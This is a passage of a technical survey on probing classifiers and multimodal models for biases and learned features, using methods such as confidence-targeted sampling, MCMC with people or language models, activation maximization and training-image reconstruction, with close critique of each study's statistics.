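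### Drawing inputs with a chosen confidence

Booth and colleagues' Bayes-TrEx draws realistic inputs from a level set, the set of inputs that the classifier labels with a given confidence. The prober chooses this confidence and a generator, which serves as the input prior. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, z (five numbers for digits and clothing), into an image g(z). The sampler changes z rather than the pixels, so it tries only images that the generator can produce.

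An exact level set is too thin to hit by chance. In the snowmobile example it is a line, and a random point in a square almost never lands exactly on a line. Booth and colleagues therefore widen it. For a single class, they give each z the weight

p(z) · exp(−(f(g(z)) − target)² / 2σ²),

where f is the classifier's confidence and σ sets the width. They used σ = 0.05 throughout and describe the choice as arbitrary. With a target of 0.5, the exponential factor is 1 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.55, 0.14 at 0.6 and 0.0003 at 0.7. The weight rises steadily toward the target, which gives the sampler a direction to move in. As σ shrinks toward zero, the samples approach the exact level set.

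For an image to count as being on the boundary between two classes, the classifier's confidences in those classes must be nearly equal, and the smaller one must exceed its confidence in every other class by about 0.5. Without the second condition, an image that the classifier confidently assigned to a third class would also qualify.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithms draw samples in proportion to such weights. The simplest version changes z slightly and compares the new weight with the old one. It always accepts an image with a higher weight, and it accepts one with a lower weight with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. If two images are equally common under the prior, a move from a confidence of 0.55 to 0.6 is accepted 22% of the time. After enough steps, the share of time the chain spends in any region matches that region's share of the total weight. Booth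 and colleagues used this version where they had no gradients. Elsewhere they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make longer moves that still have a good chance of being accepted.

Nobody has a general rule for when to stop such a chain. Booth and colleagues mostly stopped after 500 samples for rendered scenes and 2,000 for digits and clothing, which took between half an hour and just over an hour on one graphics card. A search may therefore find nothing because no such image exists or because the chain was too short.

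### What Bayes-TrEx found

CLEVR is a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Booth and colleagues stopped the renderer from drawing one shape, then sampled scenes that a ready-made classifier was confident contained it. The classifier was 97.1% confident that one scene of cubes and cylinders contained one sphere. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a score, pointed to a small red cylinder. When the researchers removed the cylinder and rendered the scene again, the confidence fell to 0.1%. Removing the cylinder gives better evidence than the map because it tests the suspected cause directly.

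The table compares the sampler's results with a search through CLEVR's 15,000 test images for confident mistakes of the same kind.

| Object count wrongly reported | Mean confidence of the samples | Mistakes in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| One cylinder | 0.97 | 15 |
| One cube | 0.93 | 8 |
| One sphere | 0.84 | 5 |
| Two cylinders | 0.55 | 0 |

Booth and colleagues count the last row as a success because the test set contained no such mistake. But the samples had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so many of them were not confident mistakes.

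On Fashion-MNIST, the sampler showed that the classifier often labelled chunky shoes as bags. The test set did not reveal this, because the classifier labelled none of its ankle boots as bags, and the one "sneaker" it confidently labelled as a bag was a mislabelled bag. Of the 84 confident "mistakes" among 10,000 MNIST test images, 60 were also errors in the dataset. The chunky shoes came from a generator, so testing the classifier on photographs of real ones would be a useful check.

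The sampler also showed that ADDA, a technique for adapting a classifier to a new kind of image, made one classifier's confident predictions less reliable even though it raised overall accuracy. The classifier had been trained on house numbers, and ADDA raised its accuracy on handwritten digits from 61% to 71%. Booth and colleagues then sampled digits that each version classified with high confidence, and labelled them by hand. The original classifier was right on 80% of its confident images and the adapted one on only 71%.

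Samples at intermediate confidences show which features change as the classifier's confidence shifts from one class to another. From 8 to 9, the lower loop shrinks to a stroke. From T-shirt to trousers, two separate legs appear even in images that the classifier rates 90% T-shirt, so legs alone don't make it classify an image as trousers.

The results for ambiguous images depended heavily on the generator. Booth and colleagues found boundary images for 38 pairs of digits using a variational autoencoder (VAE), which tends to produce blurry images. The search failed with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose images were sharper and closer to real digits. The researchers suggest that it failed because the classifier is confident about every sharp digit. To support this explanation, they trained another classifier to be unsure about certain images, and the same search with a GAN then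 succeeded. The original boundary images may therefore show how the classifier handles blur as much as how it separates digits. Some were ambiguous only to the classifier. For example, a person would read the image it found ambiguous between 3 and 7 as a 7.

### Boundary images from other generators

Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, trained the generator itself to produce boundary images. They added the classifier's output to a GAN's training objective to train it to produce images that were both realistic and hard to classify. They tested 15 small classifiers on pairs such as 7 and 1 or sneaker and sandal, and generated 15,000 images for each. On average, only 14% of the images were close enough to the boundary to keep. Those images were also much less realistic, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far a set of images is from real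 ones) that was 250 points higher on average. For comparison, the blurry digits in the Bayes-TrEx experiments scored about 72.

Gomes and colleagues then grouped the remaining images by the features that the classifier computes from them, and picked the most central image of each group. This makes thousands of samples manageable, which Booth and colleagues had left for future work. For one classifier of 7s and 1s, every central image lacked part of the 7's top stroke, and a map of each pixel's contribution showed mixed evidence in that area. Gomes and colleagues conclude that the classifier has trouble learning this feature. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but a 7 without its top also looks like a 1 to people, so they may reveal little about this particular classifier. The GAN could also tend to leave out that stroke.

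Software engineers use similar tools to test classifiers before release. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) defines boundary testing as the search for inputs with balanced class confidences. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes one such tool, Mimicry, which blends the generator settings for two different images and adjusts the blend until the resulting image reaches the boundary. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an unguided search through a generator's settings can return near-duplicates or drift from the intended meaning, and proposes steering each starting image toward examples of other classes. These tools find boundary images efficiently, but they don't draw them in proportion to the input prior, so their output can show that a failure exists but not how common it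 is.

### Whether boundary images divide people

A classifier's uncertainty about a boundary image may be reasonable if people also disagree about the image, but if they all give the same answer, the uncertainty is particular to the classifier. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*.

The researchers used a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing noise in many small steps. After each step, they adjusted the image to reduce a loss computed from a classifier. Half of the images came from "uncertainty guidance", where the loss is smallest when one classifier divides its confidence equally between two chosen digits. The rest came from "controversial guidance", which adjusts the image to raise one classifier's confidence in the first digit and another's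 in the second. The researchers kept an uncertain image only if both digits had a confidence above 0.4, and a controversial image only if each classifier's confidence in its own digit was above 0.9. The controversial images therefore lie between the two classifiers' boundaries and not on either one.

The researchers recruited 400 people to name the digits and excluded 154 who failed too many check trials. For the remaining 246, the paper's appendix reports 19,952 images and 123,000 trials (500 per person), while its abstract and final table report 19,943 images and 116,715 trials. By either count, about six people saw each image.

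An image counted as a "success" if at least 80% of answers were one of the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%. It counted as "bias" if the two digits together reached 80% but almost all of those answers went to one of them, and as "failure" otherwise. Success and bias together made up nearly 80% of the images. That figure is a poor measure of disagreement, because an image that everyone reads as a 3 also counts toward it.

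The success rate is more informative, although with six viewers a single accidental answer can turn agreement into "success". The rate exceeded 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but was below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. Accidental answers should be about equally likely for every pair, so the low rates suggest that such accidents were rare and that the disagreement over 4s and 9s was real. The classifiers had boundaries between 7 and 8 in places where people saw little ambiguity.

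The researchers also compared how evenly a classifier's confidence and viewers' answers were split on each image. For VGG, one of the five networks, the rank correlation was only 0.08, so its confidence poorly predicted people's disagreements. The correlation was low partly because the researchers had chosen only images that were difficult for some classifier. After they trained VGG on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74, so the disagreements were largely predictable. Training another copy on one person's answers raised accuracy at predicting that person by about five more points, and helped for 241 of the 246 people.

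In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with facial expressions. They generated faces between pairs of six emotions, such as anger and fear, and showed each face for a fifth of a second. Their data cover 1,678 images and 22,450 trials from 66 people, or about 13 answers per image. Success and bias again added up to nearly 80%, but the criteria were different. The two intended emotions together needed only 60% of the answers, and an image counted as a success if each received more than 25%. The 25% threshold is stricter than the one for digits, and a single stray answer out of 13 can't meet it.

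The images that Wei and colleagues call "bias" and "failure" are the most useful to an auditor. People agree on what many of them show, but the classifier disagrees with people. Auditors can examine these disagreements to look for features that the classifier uses and people ignore.

### Chains driven by choices

People and many commercial language models don't report exact probabilities, but they can choose between two options, and a Markov chain can run on those choices alone. Psychologists call this method MCMC with People, and Sanborn and Griffiths introduced it in 2007. On each trial, a participant sees the current picture and a changed version, and picks the one that better fits a category such as "cat". The chosen picture becomes the current one for the next trial.

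The method works if the participant picks the new picture x' over the current picture x with probability

A = p(x')/(p(x') + p(x)),

which is the Barker rule. Here p(x) stands for the picture's probability under the participant's idea of the category. Suppose that there are only three pictures, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the current picture has 0.6 and the new one 0.2, then A = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In the opposite direction, A = 0.75. A chain that spends 60% of its time at the first picture and 20% at the second moves from first to second on 0.6 × 0.25 = 15% of the trials that offer that comparison, and back on 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%. The flows cancel, so the chain keeps visiting the pictures in the right proportions. The new pictures must come from a symmetric rule, in which a proposal from x to x' is as likely as one from x' to x.

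The method fails if a participant always picks the better picture. The chain moves to the 0.6 picture as soon as that picture is offered and stays there, so its output identifies the peak of the category but contains no information about the other 40%. If the chain can take only small steps, it may stop at a lower peak nearby.

Most real choosers fall between these cases. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who assigns each option a value, adds random noise, and picks the option with the higher total. With a standard form of noise, the chain samples from p(x) raised to a power γ, where a larger γ means less noise. The table shows the effect on the three pictures.

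| γ | Chance of picking the 0.6 picture over a 0.2 picture | Long-run share of each picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 46%, 27%, 27% |
| 1 | 75% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 2 | 90% | 82%, 9%, 9% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99%, 0.4%, 0.4% |
| No noise | 100% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The category is the same in every row. A narrow set of samples can therefore mean either a narrow category or a very consistent chooser, and the chain's samples don't show which.

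For language models, the temperature setting controls part of this noise. If a model answers with a single letter and its probabilities at temperature 1 follow the Barker rule, then γ is 1 divided by the temperature, and a temperature of zero turns sampling into peak-finding. Training may have made a model's choices sharper or flatter than the rule requires. A prober can test the rule by repeating each comparison many times. If the model picks A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often as the reverse, the rule predicts that it will pick A over C six times as often as the reverse.

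A binary choice carries at most one bit of information, so these chains are slow. Harrison and colleagues replaced the choice with a slider that changes one property of the stimulus, such as a colour's hue. The participant moves the slider to the best position, and the next trial's slider changes another property, such as lightness. This is Gibbs sampling, which draws each coordinate in turn while holding the others fixed. It needs no rule for proposing changes, but it assumes that people choose slider positions in proportion to the probabilities they assign them, rather than always choosing the best one.

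Harrison and colleagues compared the methods on eight colour words, including "lemon" and "eggshell", with five chains of 30 steps per word. New participants then rated how well the sampled colours matched the words. The slider chains improved faster and earned higher ratings than the choice chains. Averaging ten people's settings at every step raised the ratings further, but it also removes noise, which pushes the chain toward the peak. Samples near the peak get higher ratings, so a method can score well while losing the category's spread. In a further experiment that allowed for this trade-off, the slider method still outperformed binary choices.

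### Colour categories in GPT-4

*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) applied both kinds of chain to GPT-4, a leading model at the time, using six objects: chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell and lavender. GPT-4 received each colour as three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness, so the experiment tested its knowledge of colour codes rather than its perception of colour.

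In the MCMC version, GPT-4 chose which of two codes better matched the object. On 90% of trials the new code was close to the current one, and on the rest it came from anywhere in the colour space, so the chain could escape a local peak. The researchers randomized the order of the options, which prevents a preference for "Option A" from pulling the chain toward particular colours, although such a preference still adds noise. In the Gibbs version, GPT-4 filled in one missing number of a code. The researchers also used two simpler methods. In "direct prompting" they asked GPT-4 for a code outright, and in "direct sampling" they asked whether a random code matched the object. They set the temperature to 1.0 and ran each sampling method four times for 500 steps.

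Researchers can check convergence by running several chains from different starting points and testing whether the results no longer depend on where the chains began. The usual statistic, R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value near 1 means that the chains cover the same region, and researchers often accept values up to 1.1. The Gibbs chains typically converged within about ten steps, while the MCMC chains took much longer. Chains can agree without sampling the right distribution, for example when they all climb to the same peak.

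Zhu and colleagues then compared GPT-4's colours with the human colours Harrison and colleagues had collected. They divided the colour space into 18 × 10 × 10 = 1,800 bins and calculated the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no bins. Of the 24 distances, 21 were above 0.85. They also measured how far apart the two most common colours were. The averages over the six objects are as follows.

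| Method | Distance between distributions | Distance between peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.96 | 7.2 |
| Direct sampling | 0.96 | 5.0 |
| MCMC | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| Gibbs sampling | 0.95 | 6.6 |

The averages show a clear advantage over the two simpler methods only for MCMC, and direct sampling located the peaks almost as well as MCMC did. Gibbs sampling barely beat the simpler methods on the first measure and did worse than direct sampling on the second. The averages therefore only partly support the paper's conclusion that both chain methods clearly outperform the simpler ones.

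The distances are also hard to interpret, because 500 samples can't fill 1,800 bins. Suppose that GPT-4 and people had exactly the same colour categories. If each category were spread evenly over some number of bins, and the comparison used plain counts from 500 GPT-4 samples and 150 human ones (five chains of 30), chance alone would produce roughly these distances:

| Bins in the category | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
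|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 1,800 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The table includes squared distances because the formula printed in the paper gives the square. The true floor is probably higher than these figures, since neighbouring steps of a chain resemble each other. If each sample were equivalent to only 50 independent draws, the expected distance for 200 bins would rise to 0.88. Direct sampling has a further disadvantage, since it keeps only the codes that GPT-4 accepted and so leaves fewer samples to compare.

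The human colours also came from the averaged slider method, which narrows a category toward its peak, so a model with the same categories as people would still look different if it were sampled at full width. Some of the mismatch is probably real, since a colour such as lemon yellow should fill far fewer than 200 bins, but distances near 0.9 don't show how much of it is real. Comparing one half of the human chains with the other half would have given a baseline.

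### Faces and objects in newer models

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) extended the method to pictures and to four newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL 235B and Gemini 3 Flash. An image generator produced faces, artworks, objects and photographs, with ten sliders for each domain. The face sliders controlled features such as eyeglasses, smiling and skin colour.

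Letting the models move the sliders did not work because they went back and forth in tiny steps. Changing all ten sliders at once would have required very small changes to keep the rejection rate down. The researchers therefore combined the two human methods. They moved one slider at a time to a random position, generated the images before and after the change, and asked the model which better fit a description such as "trustworthy". The chosen image became the starting point for the next trial. For each of 23 descriptions, they ran ten chains of 2,000 trials per model.

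They first tested the procedure on the eight colour words, using only Qwen3-VL. The samples for every word centred on the expected colour, such as yellow for "lemon". This confirms that the chains can find the right region, but it doesn't show that they recover its width.

In the main experiment, a median slider position of 0.5 means no preference. The eyeglasses slider had the highest position for "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious" faces, and the smiling slider had the highest for "fun" and "trustworthy" faces. All four models put the slider labelled "East Asian" below 0.5 for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". Gemini had the most extreme values, with 0.16 on the "East Asian" slider for "attractive" and 0.87 on the "masculine/receding hairline" slider for "criminal".

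Gemini could be more extreme partly because its choices are more consistent. Suppose a model's preference rises steadily along a slider and gives a median of 0.62. The same preference would give a median of 0.72 with half the noise in the model's choices, and 0.83 with a quarter of the noise. Comparing the strength of a bias between models therefore requires a separate measure of how consistently each one chooses, though the direction of the bias doesn't depend on consistency.

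Convergence was also poor for the faces. The table gives the share of new images each model accepted and the share of sliders whose R̂ exceeded 1.1, the limit Zhu and colleagues used.

| Model | Median R̂ | Sliders above 1.1 | Median acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.11 | 49% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.20 | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 1.33 | 81% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.33 | 90% | 15% |

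Each of the ten sliders gets only 200 of the 2,000 trials, so at an acceptance rate of 15% it moves about 30 times per chain. The most striking face results come from the model whose chains had converged least. Chains converged better on objects, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had median values of 1.02 and 1.03.

The slider names are also uncertain, because the researchers assigned them automatically by matching changes in the images to a list of descriptions. For the "East Asian" slider, the next-best matches were bloodshot eyes, freckled skin and monolid eyes. For "smiling", they included two Asian ethnicities. A model could therefore be responding to a change other than the one the slider is named for. Cherep and colleagues call the demographic results "candidate implicit biases" and attribute them to the generator, sliders and model together. Agreement between four models makes it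 less likely that the results come from a quirk of one model, but all four were tested on images from the same generator.

The researchers also compared the chains with simpler questions about images in which only one slider varied. Ratings and paired choices both gave flatter results than the chains. The gap was larger where the sliders interacted (correlation 0.63), which fits the idea that the chains pick up preferences for combinations of features. But Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the chains' more concentrated results aren't necessarily more accurate.

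### Using answer probabilities without a chain

When a model reports probabilities for a short list of answers, a prober can estimate its default answers without any chain. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, do this for social bias, with answers such as "male", "female" and "unknown". They take the logarithm of each answer's probability relative to a reference answer, and treat the result for prompt i as

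yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise.

Here u is the default shared by all the prompts, and δᵢ is the evidence that prompt i supplies. They estimate u by gradient descent, but their assumptions also give a direct formula:

u = Σ(yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + τσ²),

where m is the number of prompts, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ controls how strongly the estimate shrinks toward "no preference". With many prompts, this is simply the average log-ratio after subtracting the evidence.

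To test the method, Cheng and colleagues gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet. A random string contains no evidence for any of the 26 shifts, so δᵢ is zero. Each model still favoured certain shifts, though the pattern differed between models, and the estimates had narrow margins of error. The method also worked on artificial data with a known default.

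The method is harder to apply to real questions because the prober has to supply δᵢ. If a question that seems neutral contains a real hint, the formula includes the hint's effect in its estimate of the model's bias, and adding more prompts of the same kind narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate. The method also recovers a distribution over answers rather than inputs, so it can show that a model tends to answer "male" when the evidence is balanced, but not which features of a picture or sentence would change that answer.

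## Building an input that a class scores highly

Activation maximization produces a single extreme input instead of a spread of samples. The prober starts from noise and keeps changing it to raise the score of a chosen class until the score stops rising. Researchers call the resulting picture a feature visualization. It can reveal a pattern nobody thought to look for, but it may not resemble any input the classifier will ever receive, and a developer can tamper with the result.

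### Following the gradient

Let f_c(x) be the logit of class c for an image x. The prober looks for

x* = argmax f_c(x)

by repeatedly applying the update

x ← x + η ∇f_c(x).

The gradient ∇f_c(x) gives how fast the logit rises as each pixel gets brighter, η sets the step size, and the classifier's weights stay fixed. In the snowmobile example, the gradient is always (4, 2), so with η = 0.1 each step adds 0.4 to the snow and 0.2 to the vehicle. Starting from s = 0.2 and v = 0.2, two steps produce full snow (s = 1), a vehicle strength of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.90. At that point, the snow is stronger than the vehicle, which correctly suggests that snow counts for more.

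In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input and the score has many peaks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that gradient ascent therefore finds only a local maximum, so different starting images can lead to different results. Plain gradient ascent also tends to produce fine-grained noise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares this noise to the patterns in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change the label a classifier assigns.

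Most versions add terms that keep the picture legible. *SALVE* (2025) uses the usual ones to visualize a network's internal features, and for a class they give

x* = argmax [ f_c(T(x)) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x) ].

The first term rewards anything in the image that raises the score. T is a random shift, rotation or change of scale, redrawn at every step, so a pattern remains only if it raises the score in many positions. The term ‖x‖² penalizes large pixel values. TV(x), the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes noise more than smooth areas.

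For a linear classifier with template w, the best image without T and TV is w/(2λ₁), so the size penalty λ₁ only changes the template's strength. For the snowmobile classifier, λ₁ = 2 gives full snow and half a vehicle. Raising λ₁ to 4 halves both amounts, and the classifier then labels the picture "not a snowmobile". A heavy penalty can therefore produce an "ideal" image of a class that the classifier doesn't assign to that class.

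Some searches maximize the class's confidence instead of its logit. Confidence depends on every class's logit, so the search can also raise it by removing features of other classes. The resulting picture shows what distinguishes the class from the others and may leave out much of what its members have in common.

### High confidence far from any real image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that such a search can produce images people don't recognize as the class. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's confidences. It keeps the best image found so far for each class, changes a randomly chosen one, and replaces the stored image for any class in which the new one scores higher.

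One version of the evolutionary search changed each pixel independently. Within 50 generations, it produced static for each digit that a classifier with a 0.94% error rate labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. It was less effective against AlexNet, which classifies photographs. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Another version built images from regular shapes, symmetries and repetitions, and reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

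Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier only has to separate the classes in its training data. It divides the whole input space, and the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part real examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can be far from both the boundary and every real example.

The number of pixels makes this worse. Suppose a linear classifier takes an image of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit increases it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. This is enough to overturn almost any decision, though a person would barely notice the change to the image.

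The unrecognizable images still contained information about the classifier. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. This suggests the network responded more to parts than to their arrangement.

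Some of these patterns come from the training data or the task, and others are specific to one network. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, each network gave the same label to an average of 64% of the images evolved for the other. But both networks had at least 99% confidence in only 6% of the images. Testing a pattern on a second network trained this way is a simple check, since a pattern that works on only one network is unlikely to come from a bias in the data.

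Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training set as a separate class, retrained the networks, and ran the search again. Fifteen rounds of this did not help for digits, but one round for ImageNet cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of image generator into the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the generator's style.

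### Weak and strong priors

The penalties act as a weak input prior, since they favour smooth images without specifying their content. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) use this approach in *Prototype Generation*. They first adjust a random image until the classifier gives every class roughly the same confidence. They then change the pixels for 512 steps to raise one logit, while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and applying large random shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

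A prototype for "academic gown", made from a ResNet-18, prominently showed a light-skinned face. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns than on lighter-skinned people, and collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. The 12.5-point gap is in the predicted direction, but its standard error is about 9 points with 50 photographs per group, so chance could explain it. The groups may also have been smaller than reported, because 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number.

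Another prediction has better support. The prototype for "mortarboard", the square academic cap, showed much less of a face, so Tagade and Rumbelow expected a face to shift the network's output from "mortarboard" toward "academic gown". Accuracy on mortarboard photographs was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one. Average confidence in "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25, although none of the photographs contained a gown.

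A strong prior restricts the search to realistic images by changing a generator's input instead of the pixels, as Bayes-TrEx does. The resulting images are much easier to interpret, but *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that it is unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator.

Görgün and colleagues use real photographs instead of a generator to guide the image. They change the image until the values inside the network have the same distribution as those for a set of reference images, such as random training photographs of the class. This discourages images that repeat a feature many times, such as a dog's face, because real photographs rarely do. But if every reference photograph contains snow, matching them will favour snow whether or not it affects the label. Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem for internal neurons and reduce it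 by weighting each value by its estimated relevance to the target.

### From optimized images to a written report

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as the prior and searches over words. The search starts with a sentence containing blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills the blanks, the diffusion model (Stable Diffusion) draws the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. The gradient of the classifier's confidence flows back through the picture and the words to a list of 768 numbers placed in front of the sentence. The search changes only those numbers, to steer BERT toward words whose pictures score higher.

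The gradient is weak after passing through so many stages. DEXTER therefore records which word has worked best in each blank, on average over all attempts, and also trains the 768 numbers to make BERT predict that word. With several blanks, this addition raised the share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the target class from 12% to 75%.

To write a report, the system collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini, a vision-language model, describes each in one sentence. A second copy reads the 50 descriptions, lists the features that seem to matter, and must finish by stating whether the class is biased.

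The words alone can be informative. For a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds, Carnemolla and colleagues obtained "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. All eight words fit the backgrounds that accompany their class in the training data, and none names a bird. For blonde hair, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", which fits a training set with few blond men.

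To test whether the search helps, they compared its prompts with simpler ones on 30 ImageNet classes. Earlier researchers had labelled the most important features as spurious for 15 of the classes and as core, meaning part of the object, for the other 15. The table shows the share of 100 pictures per class that the classifier, a ResNet-50, assigned to the target class.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All |
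|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43% | 86% | 65% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% | 60% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer, an earlier method | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% | 75% |

Nearly all of the gain over the class name comes from the spurious classes, as expected if the search finds surroundings that the classifier relies on but the class name doesn't mention.

The test of the written reports is weaker. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate faces aged 20–29 from faces aged 50–59. One was trained on balanced data, and the other on data that overrepresented men in the younger group and women in the older one. The system wrote a report on each class of each classifier, and 100 online workers rated the reports from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.20 and 4.10 for the biased classifier and 3.89 and 3.88 for the balanced one.

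The question told the workers either that men had been overrepresented or that the data had been balanced, then asked whether the report accurately identified the presence or absence of gender bias. High ratings therefore show that the workers could recognize a bias they already knew about, but not that they would have discovered it from the report alone. A better test would hide which classifier each report described and ask readers to work out which one was biased.

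The report on the biased classifier's younger class lists skin tone and idealized facial features before it mentions a "slight focus" on male subjects. Nobody had deliberately introduced the first two. The caption instructions ask for ethnicity and age but not gender, which may explain why skin tone is so prominent. The report on the older class says the pictures look too young and attributes this to social standards of attractiveness. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had learned to use gender, so it could classify a young-looking woman as 50–59, although the diffusion model may also tend to draw young faces.

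The automatic scores have similar problems. A language model given the same instructions as the workers rated the reports 4.48 on average, compared with the workers' 4.01. Carnemolla and colleagues treat the two sets of ratings as equivalent within half a point, but the ratings for one report differ by 0.91. The reports also had an average similarity of 0.90 to reports that the same system wrote from training images. All the reports follow one template and discuss the same two age groups, so even mismatched reports might score highly. The similarity between the biased classifier's reports and the balanced classifier's reports would give a baseline.

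The most useful check is to test the reported cues on the classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues took the main visual cue from each of the 30 ImageNet reports, added it to the prompt, and generated new pictures. The share that the classifier assigned to the target class rose from 65% to 81%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 7 to 25 points. The share rose in 20 classes, stayed at 100% in seven and fell in three. The largest fall was 17 points for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing.

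But adding a cue can also help the generator draw the right object. The share for "space bar" rose from 6% to 57%, possibly because Stable Diffusion misunderstood the phrase without the cue. Editing the cue into or out of a fixed photograph would distinguish between the two explanations.

*DEXTER*'s appendix also describes a test for bias from the language and image models. When the search started from a wrong word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, the final share was about the same (77% against 75%). This shows that the starting word matters little, but it doesn't rule out bias from Stable Diffusion, which drew every picture in both conditions.

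### Recovering training images from the weights

Another approach is to try to recover the training images. In *Revealing Model Biases*, Mehmanchi, Nouri and Sabokrou (2023) reason that if a network learned to recognize animals, its weights should contain enough information to reconstruct images of animals. If it learned a shortcut instead, the reconstructions should show the shortcut or be of poor quality.

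They use a reconstruction method by Niv Haim and colleagues, which rests on a theorem about how certain networks finish training. If θ is the list of weights, xᵢ a training image and yᵢ its label (+1 or −1), then after long enough training the weights point in the direction of

Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ∇_θ f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The coefficient λᵢ is zero except for images on the margin, which are the training images with the lowest score for their correct class. The prober makes up candidate images and coefficients, then adjusts them until the sum matches the network's weights.

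For a linear classifier, the gradient is xᵢ, so the template is a weighted sum of the hardest training images, and nobody can separate a single sum into its parts. A larger network provides many more equations, one per weight. Mehmanchi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has about 4.07 million weights, while each candidate image adds 3,073 unknowns (its pixels and its coefficient). By this rough count, the unknowns outnumber the equations beyond about 1,300 candidates, which helps explain why the method has worked only on small training sets.

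The theorem also applies only to networks with two classes and no training errors, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. Mehmanchi and colleagues met these conditions with small fully connected networks and 100 to 500 training images, and they warn that the method is not well suited to convolutional networks.

To test the idea, they added a small square to CIFAR-10 pictures, dark for vehicles and bright for animals. When the square was always in the top-left corner, the reconstructed vehicles and animals were poor, and accuracy on clean test images was low. When its position varied, both were better than with a network trained without squares.

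Mehmanchi and colleagues score a network by the average similarity between its ten best reconstructions and the matching training images. On a set of food and animal photographs, the score was 0.68 for the clean network, 0.635 with the fixed square, and 0.698 with squares in varying positions. They suggest that the squares raise the score because they are easy to reconstruct. If so, a planted bias can improve a measure meant to detect it. The score is also hard to compare across datasets. For handwritten digits it was only 0.19 because the blank backgrounds were reconstructed poorly, although the digits were clear. Computing the score also requires the training images, which an auditor could examine directly.

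### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

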